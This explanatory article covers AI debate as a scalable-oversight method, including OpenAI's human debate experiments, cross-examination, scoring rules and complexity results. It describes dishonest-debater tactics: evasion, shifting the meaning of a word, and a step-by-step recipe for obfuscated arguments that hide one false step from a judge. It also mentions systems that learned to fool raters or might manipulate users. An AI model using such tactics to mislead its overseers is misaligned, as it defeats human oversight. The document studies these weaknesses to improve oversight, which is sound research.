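# AI debate as an oversight method, and how its disputes are settled by reasoning or by data

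## What is AI debate, and what does it mean to ground a dispute?

AI debate is a method for training AI systems to answer questions when their human supervisors could neither find nor check the answers on their own. Two AI systems, the debaters, defend competing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that debater. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that know or can do more than their supervisors. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a rival method but calls debate the leading one in the field.

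### Why not simply rate the answers?

Developers usually teach an AI system what people want through human demonstrations or ratings. If people can perform a task, they demonstrate it and the system imitates them. If they can't perform it but can recognise a good performance, they rate the system's attempts. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. Both methods depend on people being able to tell good work from bad.

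When a person cannot tell whether an answer is good, their ratings reward whatever looks good. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. They also describe an OpenAI agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked right in the flat video clip that raters watched. A system can learn to do this without intending to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, observe that a system trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best. It can then produce answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that few people would notice.

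Some tasks are too large for one person to judge whether a system is doing them well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) lists economic policy and the security of a large computer network among tasks for which people have no clear way to provide a training signal. Waiting for results helps little, since a policy's effect on growth may take years to appear. Developers can instead use something quick to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a system that optimizes heavily for that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

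One remedy is to train AI systems to point out flaws in answers as well as to give them. But the judge may be unable to tell a real flaw from an invented one, so the criticism must itself be criticised, and so on. Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by continuing this process, with two systems attacking each other's arguments until what remains is simple enough for a person to decide.

### The game

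In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater learns to maximise its chance of winning.

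A model trains through self-play, repeatedly debating a copy of itself, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. The opponent improves at the same rate as the model, so the two stay evenly matched. People cannot judge every debate, so a second model learns to imitate their verdicts and judges most of the debates. After training, the model can answer a user's question without a debate, giving the answer it has learned to defend.

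Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A debater that lies faces an opponent that has the same knowledge and is rewarded for exposing the lie. If the opponent usually succeeds, honesty is the better strategy, and training should push both debaters towards it. Whether the opponent does usually succeed in a given setting is, as they say, an empirical question. The rules allow both debaters to give the same answer, so neither has to lie. But experimenters commonly assign an honest debater to defend the better answer and a dishonest one to defend the worse, then count how often the honest debater wins.

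The paper's example is a person asking where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. If the debate stopped there, the judge would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for a trip to Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

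The judge's opinion changed twice during the debate, but neither change decided the outcome. The debate ends when one side no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind. Each debater had to keep to a single line of argument, so nobody made a full comparison of Alaska and Bali, with beaches, prices and average temperatures. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won immediately, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska.

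If Bob had never heard of expedited passports, Alaska would have won, and the transcript would have looked just as orderly. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told Filan (2021) that a win is evidence for an answer only if we assume the opponent raised all the relevant criticisms. A single transcript from untrained debaters therefore shows very little about which answer is right. Debate provides rewards for training, which over many games should produce a model whose answers survive attack.

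Barnes and colleagues built this assumption into the judge's instructions for their own debates. If a debate ends early because nobody is contesting any objection, the judge must assume that no obvious objection remains that the judge would probably have accepted. A judge who follows this instruction trusts the opponent's training as much as the written arguments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, however, that once a system is finished and in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, with no opponent present.

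Debate aims only to draw out what a model knows and might not otherwise reveal. It is not meant to address failures caused by ignorance, such as Barnes's example of a robot that walks off a cliff because it does not know what cliffs are.

### Argument trees and amplification

In the holiday debate, Bali is the better choice if the person likes heat, can afford the flight and can get there in time. Getting there in time depends on the passport, which depends on how long the expedited service takes. An argument tree consists of all the claims that support an answer, each depending on the claims below it. A leaf is a claim at the end of a path, simple enough for the judge to decide directly. A debate follows one path from the answer down to a leaf.

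The opponent helps choose which path the debate follows. As Barnes described it to Filan, one debater holds a tree of arguments and the other moves down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent searches for a flaw and ends at a sound leaf, the judge has some reason to trust the branches nobody visited. Barnes distinguishes this tree from the game tree, which contains every statement either debater could make at each point, including foolish ones.

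Amplification, a method that Christiano and others developed alongside debate, uses the same kind of tree differently. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, passes them to copies of a model, and combines the replies into an answer. For the holiday, one copy would look up flight prices, another the climates and another the travel restrictions. The model is then trained to imitate the combined answers. At first its replies are useless, so it learns only what the person can answer unaided. With the model able to give those simple answers, the person can handle slightly harder questions, the model learns these too, and the process repeats.

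Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five algorithmic tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. Models trained this way learned the tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split messy real questions.

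Amplification and debate differ in who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each one. In debate, a debater with a position to defend answers them, which is why debate needs an opponent. The opponent also has a reason to think of asking about the passport, while amplification relies on someone happening to think of it.

### One path through a very large tree

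A small game shows how one path can settle a claim about a tree too big to read. Two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last match wins. Alice claims that the player who starts can always win. This means there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that takes the last match. The claim is true because Alice can start by taking one match, leaving three, and then take whatever remains after Bob takes one or two.

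With four matches the game can go in only five ways, and a sceptic could write them all out. With a hundred matches there are more than 10<sup>20</sup> ways. A judge who knows only the rules can still test the claim by letting Alice start against Bob and seeing who takes the last match, which needs at most a hundred moves. If both players are strong, whoever can force a win will do so, and Alice will win exactly when the claim is true. With 99 matches, for example, the claim would be false and Bob would win. The judge therefore doesn't need to check the other possible games, but the test is unreliable with weak players because they may miss the winning moves.

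Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, generalizes this point. In this setting, a procedure *H* replaces the human judge. *H* runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. On its own, *H* can decide the problems in the class P. If Alice may offer one statement *x* for *H* to check, the question becomes ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning "there is an *x* that passes the check". *H* can then decide the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found. If Bob may reply with *y*, the question becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where ∀ means "for every", and *H* can decide problems one level higher. Each further statement adds a level.

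Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. For each such problem, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in the debate solves it. The proof takes only a few lines because complexity theorists had already shown how to rewrite every problem in PSPACE as an alternating chain of "there is" and "for every".

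A short debate can check a very long computation by repeatedly halving it. Suppose Alice claims to know the state of a program after 2<sup>20</sup> steps, a little over a million. She must also state where the program stood at the halfway point. If the final state is wrong, at least one half of the run contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After twenty rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge carries out that step. Doubling the length of the run adds only one round. The same method can check a count of the primes below some huge number. Alice gives totals for smaller and smaller ranges, and the judge adds a few numbers and finally tests one for primality. The method breaks down if the steps of a simulation are random, because a dishonest debater can pick the randomness so that every step looks plausible while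 the outcome is very unlikely.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. Their theorem assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power, and they do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They draw from it the hope that the strength of the models, rather than the weakness of the judge, will limit what debate can do. Theoretical work since then, up to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), has looked for debate rules with provable guarantees.

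Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. They also argue that AI's advantage probably comes mostly from facts about the world that AI systems have learned and people have not, rather than from computation. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. If it appears to solve a problem that is intractable in general, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

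### Two ways of knowing

That objection is relevant to the kind of claim a debate can end in. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is step-by-step reasoning, including logic and computation. The other is generalizing from data, as when someone recognises a pattern after seeing many cases. They write that debate focuses on verifying things by reasoning. The matches, the halving procedure and the passport all fit this description, since each argument ends in something a judge can check on the spot.

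Other knowledge cannot be broken into smaller parts like this. While choosing physics questions for their debates in 2019, Barnes and colleagues tried one about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos showed beyond doubt what happens, but none of the debaters could easily find a compelling explanation of why. The team decided to avoid such questions, and wrote that they did not expect or require debate to work when a debater has empirical evidence but no explanation.

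The division is rough, and a single argument can contain both kinds of knowledge. Barnes and Christiano note that an expert may reason compactly with sophisticated concepts that they trust because of experience. Sound reasoning can therefore depend on a premise that only experience supports.

Grounding, here, is what finally settles a dispute. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the speaker hopes that every answer people rely on will end up "grounding out to a context in which the human fully understood" why it is correct. A dispute can be grounded in reasoning, when it narrows to a step that the judge can check, or in a quoted document, as long as the debaters cannot forge it. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin, so Irving and colleagues require that debaters be unable to forge any evidence they reveal, including the single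 pixels in their one experiment with images.

A dispute can also depend on what can be learned from a body of data. Suppose Bob's case for Bali had rested on the claim that people with this person's tastes tend to enjoy it, a pattern the model had learned from thousands of travellers' accounts. No single account proves the claim, and the judge cannot read them all. To ground this dispute, the judge would need a description of what the accounts collectively show, in a form that people can consult and have reason to trust. Imitative generalization aims to produce such a description by searching for a readable model of the data that people find plausible and that helps them predict it, though *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

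## How does a debate narrow a disagreement to a step the judge can check?

In the holiday debate, Alice and Bob answered each other's points, so the argument moved quickly from Bali to the passport office. A debater with a bad case has good reason to avoid answering directly. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI studied how such debaters behave, using people in place of AI systems. The team changed the rules whenever the dishonest side found a way to win.

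### Experiments with people

Each debate had two debaters who understood a physics problem and a judge who did not. Most problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful use of concepts and very little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, with no simple, decisive argument for the answer. They also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, but they preferred physics because the judge had to deal with unfamiliar concepts, as a person supervising a more knowledgeable AI system would.

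At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to have workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, judge the transcripts, and to compare their verdicts with the guesses of judges who had read nothing and of judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The workers rushed, so the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. The team then stopped looking for small statistical gains and aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, in at most ten minutes. In theory honesty has a systematic advantage, and the team wanted rules that made this advantage obvious.

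Later judges came from Positly, a service that recruits people for studies. Many were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team introduced a test, which Barnes and Christiano describe. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected careful readers who would still find the debate questions hard. Another participant, the question-definer, told the debaters what a puzzle's wording meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer.

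The team tested most of the rules on themselves, and Barnes sometimes played both sides. In August 2020 Barnes advertised for outsiders who were very good at deception and believed that some dishonest strategy should win. By then the judges had five minutes and judged only the final round. Support for the rules comes mainly from reasoning about incentives and from worked examples, which are weaker evidence than a high success rate against determined opponents would be.

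### From free text to structured rounds

The simplest dishonest tactic was evasion. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question, then asked a new one. Debaters also repeated the most persuasive part of their argument in slightly different words, and judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

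As Barnes told Filan, a layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot tell which accusation to pursue, so reading more carefully would not have helped the judge. The rules should use the debaters' knowledge of which accusation to pursue.

Under the 2019 rules, the debaters begin each round by simultaneously making one argument each, of two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Each then lists objections to the other's argument. A debater who concedes an objection has to add it to their argument. If they challenge it, it can become the subject of the next round, and the rest of the argument is no longer in dispute. The debate continues until it reaches a fixed depth or no challenged objections remain. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

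Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater claims nine, with five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The honest debater objects that there are only four up to 10. In the next round, the dishonest debater defends the count of five by claiming three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The honest debater objects that there is only one from 6 to 10. The judge can now settle the debate by checking those five numbers, of which only 7 is prime.

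Both debaters write at the same time, and each has to build an argument as well as attack the other's. In free text, a dishonest debater who went first could frame the problem misleadingly and leave the honest debater arguing over the details of that framing. Simultaneous turns also remove any advantage from speaking last. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used them because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker, though its debates were simply three turns a side.

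A debater can also mislead with claims that are all true. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, there are two primes in that range, 5 and 7, and three up to 5, but the total of five is wrong because the debater has counted 5 twice. The honest debater has no false claim to attack. The 2020 rules therefore add to every round the question of which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater can continue the debate on that question and explain the double counting there.

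Under those rules, the judge decides which answer is better, because it is often unclear whether a statement is true. "The King of France is bald" is a standard example, since France has no king. Debaters now support their answers with sub-questions and answers to them, and an opponent who disagrees proposes a better answer. The judge can prefer a helpful answer to an unhelpful one without deciding whether either is strictly true.

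The 2019 rules also told judges to assume that one of the debaters never lies or misleads. If the judge catches a debater lying, that debater therefore loses, and the judge can accept any claim both debaters agree on. Catching one lie is easier than weighing two complete cases. The assumption will often be false early in training, when both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues argued that optimal play is still honest if honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, but they worried that a judge who rewards only complete honesty might give a mostly dishonest model no reason to become slightly more honest.

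### What "the iceberg" means

Cutting an argument into short pieces removes the context that made its words clear. This caused trouble in a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, floating in a full tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume it takes up below the waterline) increases, so the water spills over.

We can see the error by using some invented numbers. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so if the ice weighs 90 grams and the air almost nothing, 90 cubic centimetres of the iceberg lie below the waterline. Suppose that at first 70 of these are ice and 20 are air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks until 90 cubic centimetres of ice are under water. It still displaces the same volume, so the water level doesn't change and nothing spills.

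The dishonest debater argues first that the iceberg's displacement increases, and second that the water therefore spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, from 70 to 90, but the water needn't spill over, because the loss of the air makes up for the extra ice. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The debater can defend the first step with the first meaning and the second step with the second. A judge who looks closely at only one step will find the debater's meaning reasonable.

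The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but in practice this did not work reliably within the character limit. The judge also can't just penalize ambiguity, because honest debaters are ambiguous too. In this debate, the word "displacement" alone could refer to the ice under the water or the weight of the whole object, and could include or exclude the displaced air.

Cross-examination keeps a debater from changing what an earlier statement meant to avoid an objection. The rules require saving a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant and show the judge its reply. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent is attacking, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning.

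In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the saved copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the copy answers at random, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge two contradictory replies. The 2019 rules suggested a limit of about ten attempts. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so only the replies a debater quotes take up the judge's time.

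A copy might also refuse to answer, or object to how the opponent framed the question. Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest debater could rephrase the question and, if that failed, quote the evasion. A debater that won't say whether a claim is true should not be able to rely on it later. The researchers still thought a strategy mixing evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination.

When only one word is ambiguous, the honest debater can ask what it means before deciding where to attack. A complicated concept may have too many details to ask about, so the honest debater would need to predict the replies. Barnes's answer was that the two debaters would be copies of the same model and would share activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. Without this sharing, as a reader of Barnes and colleagues' write-up objected, identical debaters might spend their effort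 on their own positions and not know each other's plans.

Barnes had earlier considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but no debater could prepare for every branch of a large tree. Chelsea Voss came up with the idea of asking a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened next, which holds the debater to what it meant without requiring it to write everything down first. People can't save copies of themselves, so the experimenters used substitutes. If a reply surprised the opponent, the debate could return to the original statement and continue from there. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered the question.

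This is much easier with language models. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that one can question the same model after removing the earlier messages from its context, the text it is given. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true.

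Cross-examination may make training less stable. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own saved copies, although the opponent and the copies are all the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates must make the same move or lose and cannot coordinate secretly. In an equilibrium, neither team would gain by switching strategies. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium, so training on such a game might never settle.

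### Paying to choose the next branch

In structured rounds, someone has to decide which disagreement to pursue, and the judge would be guessing. If the debaters take turns at random, a dishonest debater can ask the same question whenever its turn comes, and the debate may never reach a step the judge can check. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method whose debates always end in draws is unusable.

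Under the 2020 rules, a debater must give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. After each round, both debaters state whether they will do so. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, one of them is selected at random.

If debaters lose points each time they choose a branch, only a debater that can reach a winning leaf earns those points back. Suppose a win adds 10 points, a loss subtracts 10, a draw adds nothing, and each choice of branch subtracts 1. The honest debater knows of an error four levels down. It chooses four branches, shows the judge the error and wins, finishing with 6 points. The dishonest debater can explore a sound argument in the same way, but after four choices it arrives at a true claim and loses, finishing with −14. If it instead uses its four choices to repeat the same question and the debate ends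 in a draw, it finishes with −4 and the honest debater with 0.

The fee has to be small compared with the prize. If the fee were 3 points per choice, the honest debater would give up 12 points to reach the error and would do better to accept a draw. A deeper tree requires more choices, so it needs a smaller fee or a larger prize.

Payments also deal with circular arguments, in which a claim supports itself. The judge does not trust a disputed claim by default. The honest debater can give a different answer and decline to pay. The dishonest debater then has to pay for a chain of reasoning that never reaches a leaf.

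### Claims that are only probable

Debaters are often unsure, and should be able to express this as a probability. But training them only to win as often as possible would make them overconfident. Suppose claims of a certain kind are true 98% of the time, and the honest debater gives that probability. If the dishonest debater says 99.99%, it is closer whenever the claim turns out to be true, so it wins 98 times out of 100.

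Barnes and Christiano's solution is a proper scoring rule, which gives a debater its highest expected score when it reports the probability it actually believes. Their rule measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's, so the size of an error matters as well as who was closer. If the honest debater gave the actual outcome probability *p* and the dishonest debater gave it *q*, the honest debater gains ln(*p*/*q*) points relative to its opponent, where ln is the natural logarithm.

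For each of the 98 true claims, the honest debater scores ln(0.98/0.9999), a loss of about 0.02 points. For each of the two false claims, it scores ln(0.02/0.0001), a gain of about 5.3 points, because it gave a 2% chance that the claim was false and its opponent gave only 0.01%. Over all 100 claims, it loses about 2 points and gains about 10.6, so it finishes about 8.6 points ahead despite losing 98 times. The rules therefore train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their number of wins.

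Probabilities cause a second difficulty when the answers to two questions depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater's case needs claims A and B to both be true. The honest debater knows from other evidence that at least one is false, but doesn't know which. If it gives each claim a 50% chance and the judge treats them as independent, the judge will calculate a 25% chance that both are true. The rules therefore make later answers conditional on earlier ones. The honest debater gives A a 50% chance and then, assuming A is true, gives B a 0% chance. Multiplying these gives the correct answer, a 0% chance that both are true.

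### What cross-examination adds in theory

Without cross-examination, debate cannot solve problems beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the result of perfect play by trying every possible continuation one at a time. This would need only about as much memory as the transcript occupies.

The halving procedure shows the limit. Alice has to describe the state of a long program run at its midpoint. If the program's memory at that point holds more information than the judge could ever read, her description can only be vague. She can then let it refer to one state when Bob attacks the first half of the run and to another when he attacks the second half, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg".

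With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice saved at the start about any single bit of the program's memory at any step. The copy doesn't know which half is in dispute. If Alice answers consistently from one complete history of the run, that history must contain a false step, and Bob can steer the debate towards it. If her answers vary, he can show the judge a contradiction. She therefore has to act as if she had committed to a record that is far too long to write down.

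This raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if those solutions are exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use the term cross-examination for a simpler procedure. Alice writes out every intermediate result of a computation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. If the computation is a circuit of *m* logic gates, each combining two bits into one, the judge needs to read at most log<sub>2</sub> *m* + 3 bits. With 2<sup>20</sup> gates, that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate Bob chose, and three for the gate's output and two inputs.

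Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which always know where an error is. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA, where a correct "yes" has a polynomial-length proof that a fast checker can verify using random numbers. The debaters must therefore be able to write out the whole argument. The team met a similar limit in its physics debates. An honest debater could be sure that a long argument reached a false conclusion without knowing which step was wrong, so it could not tell which branch to pursue.

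## Why can a long argument hide its error from both debaters?

Cross-examination does not help an honest debater that does not know which claim to ask about. Under the 2019 rules, the judge accepts an argument if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues saw that a dishonest debater could exploit this rule by constructing a very large, slightly flawed argument.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when only a few of its steps are wrong and neither debater can find them, although both know that the conclusion is false. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano had no remedy, and they thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate. The corresponding problem in amplification is a question split into subquestions that the model cannot answer. Nobody can tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

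### The factors of a large number

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime without finding either of them. For example, if 15 were prime, dividing 2<sup>14</sup> by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 4, so 15 is not prime, and the calculation never uses 3 or 5. The Miller-Rabin test, which refines this idea, works on numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such numbers is much harder, and no fast method for ordinary computers is publicly known.

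Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater reports the result of a primality test and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that no prime factor lies below *X* and that none lies above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. If it always could, it could find the factors by repeating the question for smaller and smaller ranges.

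*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same strategy with more pieces. The dishonest debater divides the range into intervals, claims that none of them contains a factor, and then divides whichever interval the opponent challenges. After 40 halvings there are about a trillion intervals, and at most two contain a factor.

The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, claiming that it contains a mistake but is too long for anyone to find it. If the judge checks a step from either side, it will be correct in the honest proof and almost certainly correct in the dishonest argument too.

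Barnes and Christiano did not rest their case on this example, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a proof like this is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody finds a mistake, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor means very little. Barnes told Filan that the proof would not even be very long. Judges could also refuse arguments that depend on a problem known to be hard. Barnes and Christiano worried that debaters could make obfuscated arguments about ordinary subjects, with nothing to warn the judge.

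### Splitting a false claim

In Barnes and Christiano's general recipe, the debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge assumes it. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the process for each of these two claims.

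Suppose a debater has to defend the false claim that a company will go bankrupt this year. It might say that the company's largest customer is about to leave, and that the company could not survive the loss. If neither debater knows what the customer will do, the honest debater doesn't know whether to dispute that the customer will leave or that losing it would bankrupt the company.

A version in formal logic lets us count the errors exactly. The statement "*A* implies *F*", written *A* ⇒ *F*, is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Let *F* be the false claim that the dishonest debater must defend. The debater picks a statement *A* that seems equally likely to be true or false, and claims:

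(1) *A*

(2) *A* ⇒ *F*

Together these prove *F*. If *A* is true, claim 2 is false, and if *A* is false, claim 1 is false. To defend claim 1, the debater picks another such statement, *B*, and claims:

(1.1) *B* ⇒ *A*

(1.2) (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*

To defend claim 2, it picks *C* and claims:

(2.1) *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

(2.2) (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

Suppose *A* is true. Claims 1.1 and 1.2 are then both true, because each is an implication that ends in *A*, and an implication with a true conclusion is always true. But *A* ⇒ *F* is false. If *C* is true, claim 2.1 is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion, while 2.2 is true because its premise is false. If *C* is false, 2.1 is true and 2.2 is false.

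Now suppose *A* is false. Then *A* ⇒ *F* is true, and so are 2.1 and 2.2, which both end in it. The error is in 1.1 if *B* is true and in 1.2 if *B* is false. There are four cases, equally likely if *A*, *B* and *C* are independent:

| *A* | *B* or *C* | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | *C* is true | 2.1 |
| True | *C* is false | 2.2 |
| False | *B* is true | 1.1 |
| False | *B* is false | 1.2 |

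The debater defends *A* with "*B* ⇒ *A*" instead of "*B*" because a false *B* would add an error even when *A* was true. With the longer form, a true claim splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. The number of errors therefore stays at one, however many times the debater splits the claims. After *k* rounds there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> leaves, one of them false, and a random check finds it with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. That is one in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty.

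Letting the honest debater choose the branches does not help, because each choice is a guess between two halves that are equally likely to contain the error. Under the scores used earlier, a debater gets 10 points for a win and −10 for a loss, and loses 1 point for each choice. An honest debater that guesses its way down four levels wins one time in 16 and scores −12.75 on average, so it would do better to accept a draw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

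The construction works only if the debaters can't tell whether *A*, *B* and *C* are true but the judge can decide the leaves. Factoring meets both conditions because it is easy to divide by one candidate factor, but there are far too many candidates for the debaters to try them all. Logic alone can't show whether debaters can find such statements in other subjects.

### The physics arguments

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They published argument trees for three of them, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each point in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions below it should together imply its own dishonest answer. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the error without examining every point. At all the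 early branches, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the error.

For comparison, the researchers began writing out honest arguments in the same form. One tree already had around 30 points when it was less than half complete. The largest disagreement at its leaves was between about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater there, a judge would often have to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

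Such small differences matter when an argument needs every one of its claims to be true. Thirty independent claims that are each 96% likely have a 29% chance of all being true, but at 99% each, the chance is 74%. A judge who can't distinguish 96% from 99% therefore can't tell whether to believe the conclusion.

A second honest tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 points but had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had decided one of those points. The debater would have needed to go back and restructure that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

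The team also used obfuscated arguments in free-text debates, so the tactic does not depend on structured rounds. It was less clear that the tactic helped there, because dishonest debaters can already evade questions and change the subject in free text.

All this is weak evidence that the tactic works in general. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written several of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that with practice someone could become good at writing them. This made Barnes pessimistic about debate, but Barnes didn't think others should necessarily be convinced. The team also had not tested systematically whether other experts could find the errors. Even if people are bad at making such arguments, AI systems might be better at it.

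A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* saw some hope in the fact that an obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many leaves. This is easy in arguments about a number's factors, but the reader suggested that it may often be difficult elsewhere, perhaps in ways that people could recognise. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still described the search for a way around the problem as active research.

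### What the judge sees

Irving and colleagues had already recognised that the best move in a debate might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people could create such situations on purpose in ordinary language, and that the result looked much like honest debate. In both the honest and the deliberately created case, the judge sees a long, complicated argument. One debater says that an error is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the argument, while the other says that it probably contains an error but can't point to it.

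Checking a few steps hardly helps. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and the judge checks ten at random. All ten will be correct if the argument is sound, but they will also be correct 99% of the time if one step is false. Finding all ten correct would therefore raise a judge's confidence in the argument only from 50% to about 50.2%.

If the judge's general rule is to accept arguments in which nobody can find an error, obfuscated arguments win. If the rule is instead to reject long arguments whenever the opponent claims there is a hidden error, a dishonest debater can defeat any long honest argument by making that claim.

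Random checks do work if an argument can fail only when many of its steps are wrong. If at least a tenth would have to be wrong, checking 44 steps at random finds an error in a failed argument 99% of the time, however long the argument is. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust arguments that are robust in this way, or short enough for the debaters to find even a single error. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind.

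Two signs that might give away an obfuscated argument can also appear in honest ones. An obfuscated argument does not follow the reasoning that led the debater to its belief, but an honest debater may also have to replace its own shortcuts with an argument the judge can follow. Obfuscated arguments are also long and depend on every step, but the same is true of many honest ones.

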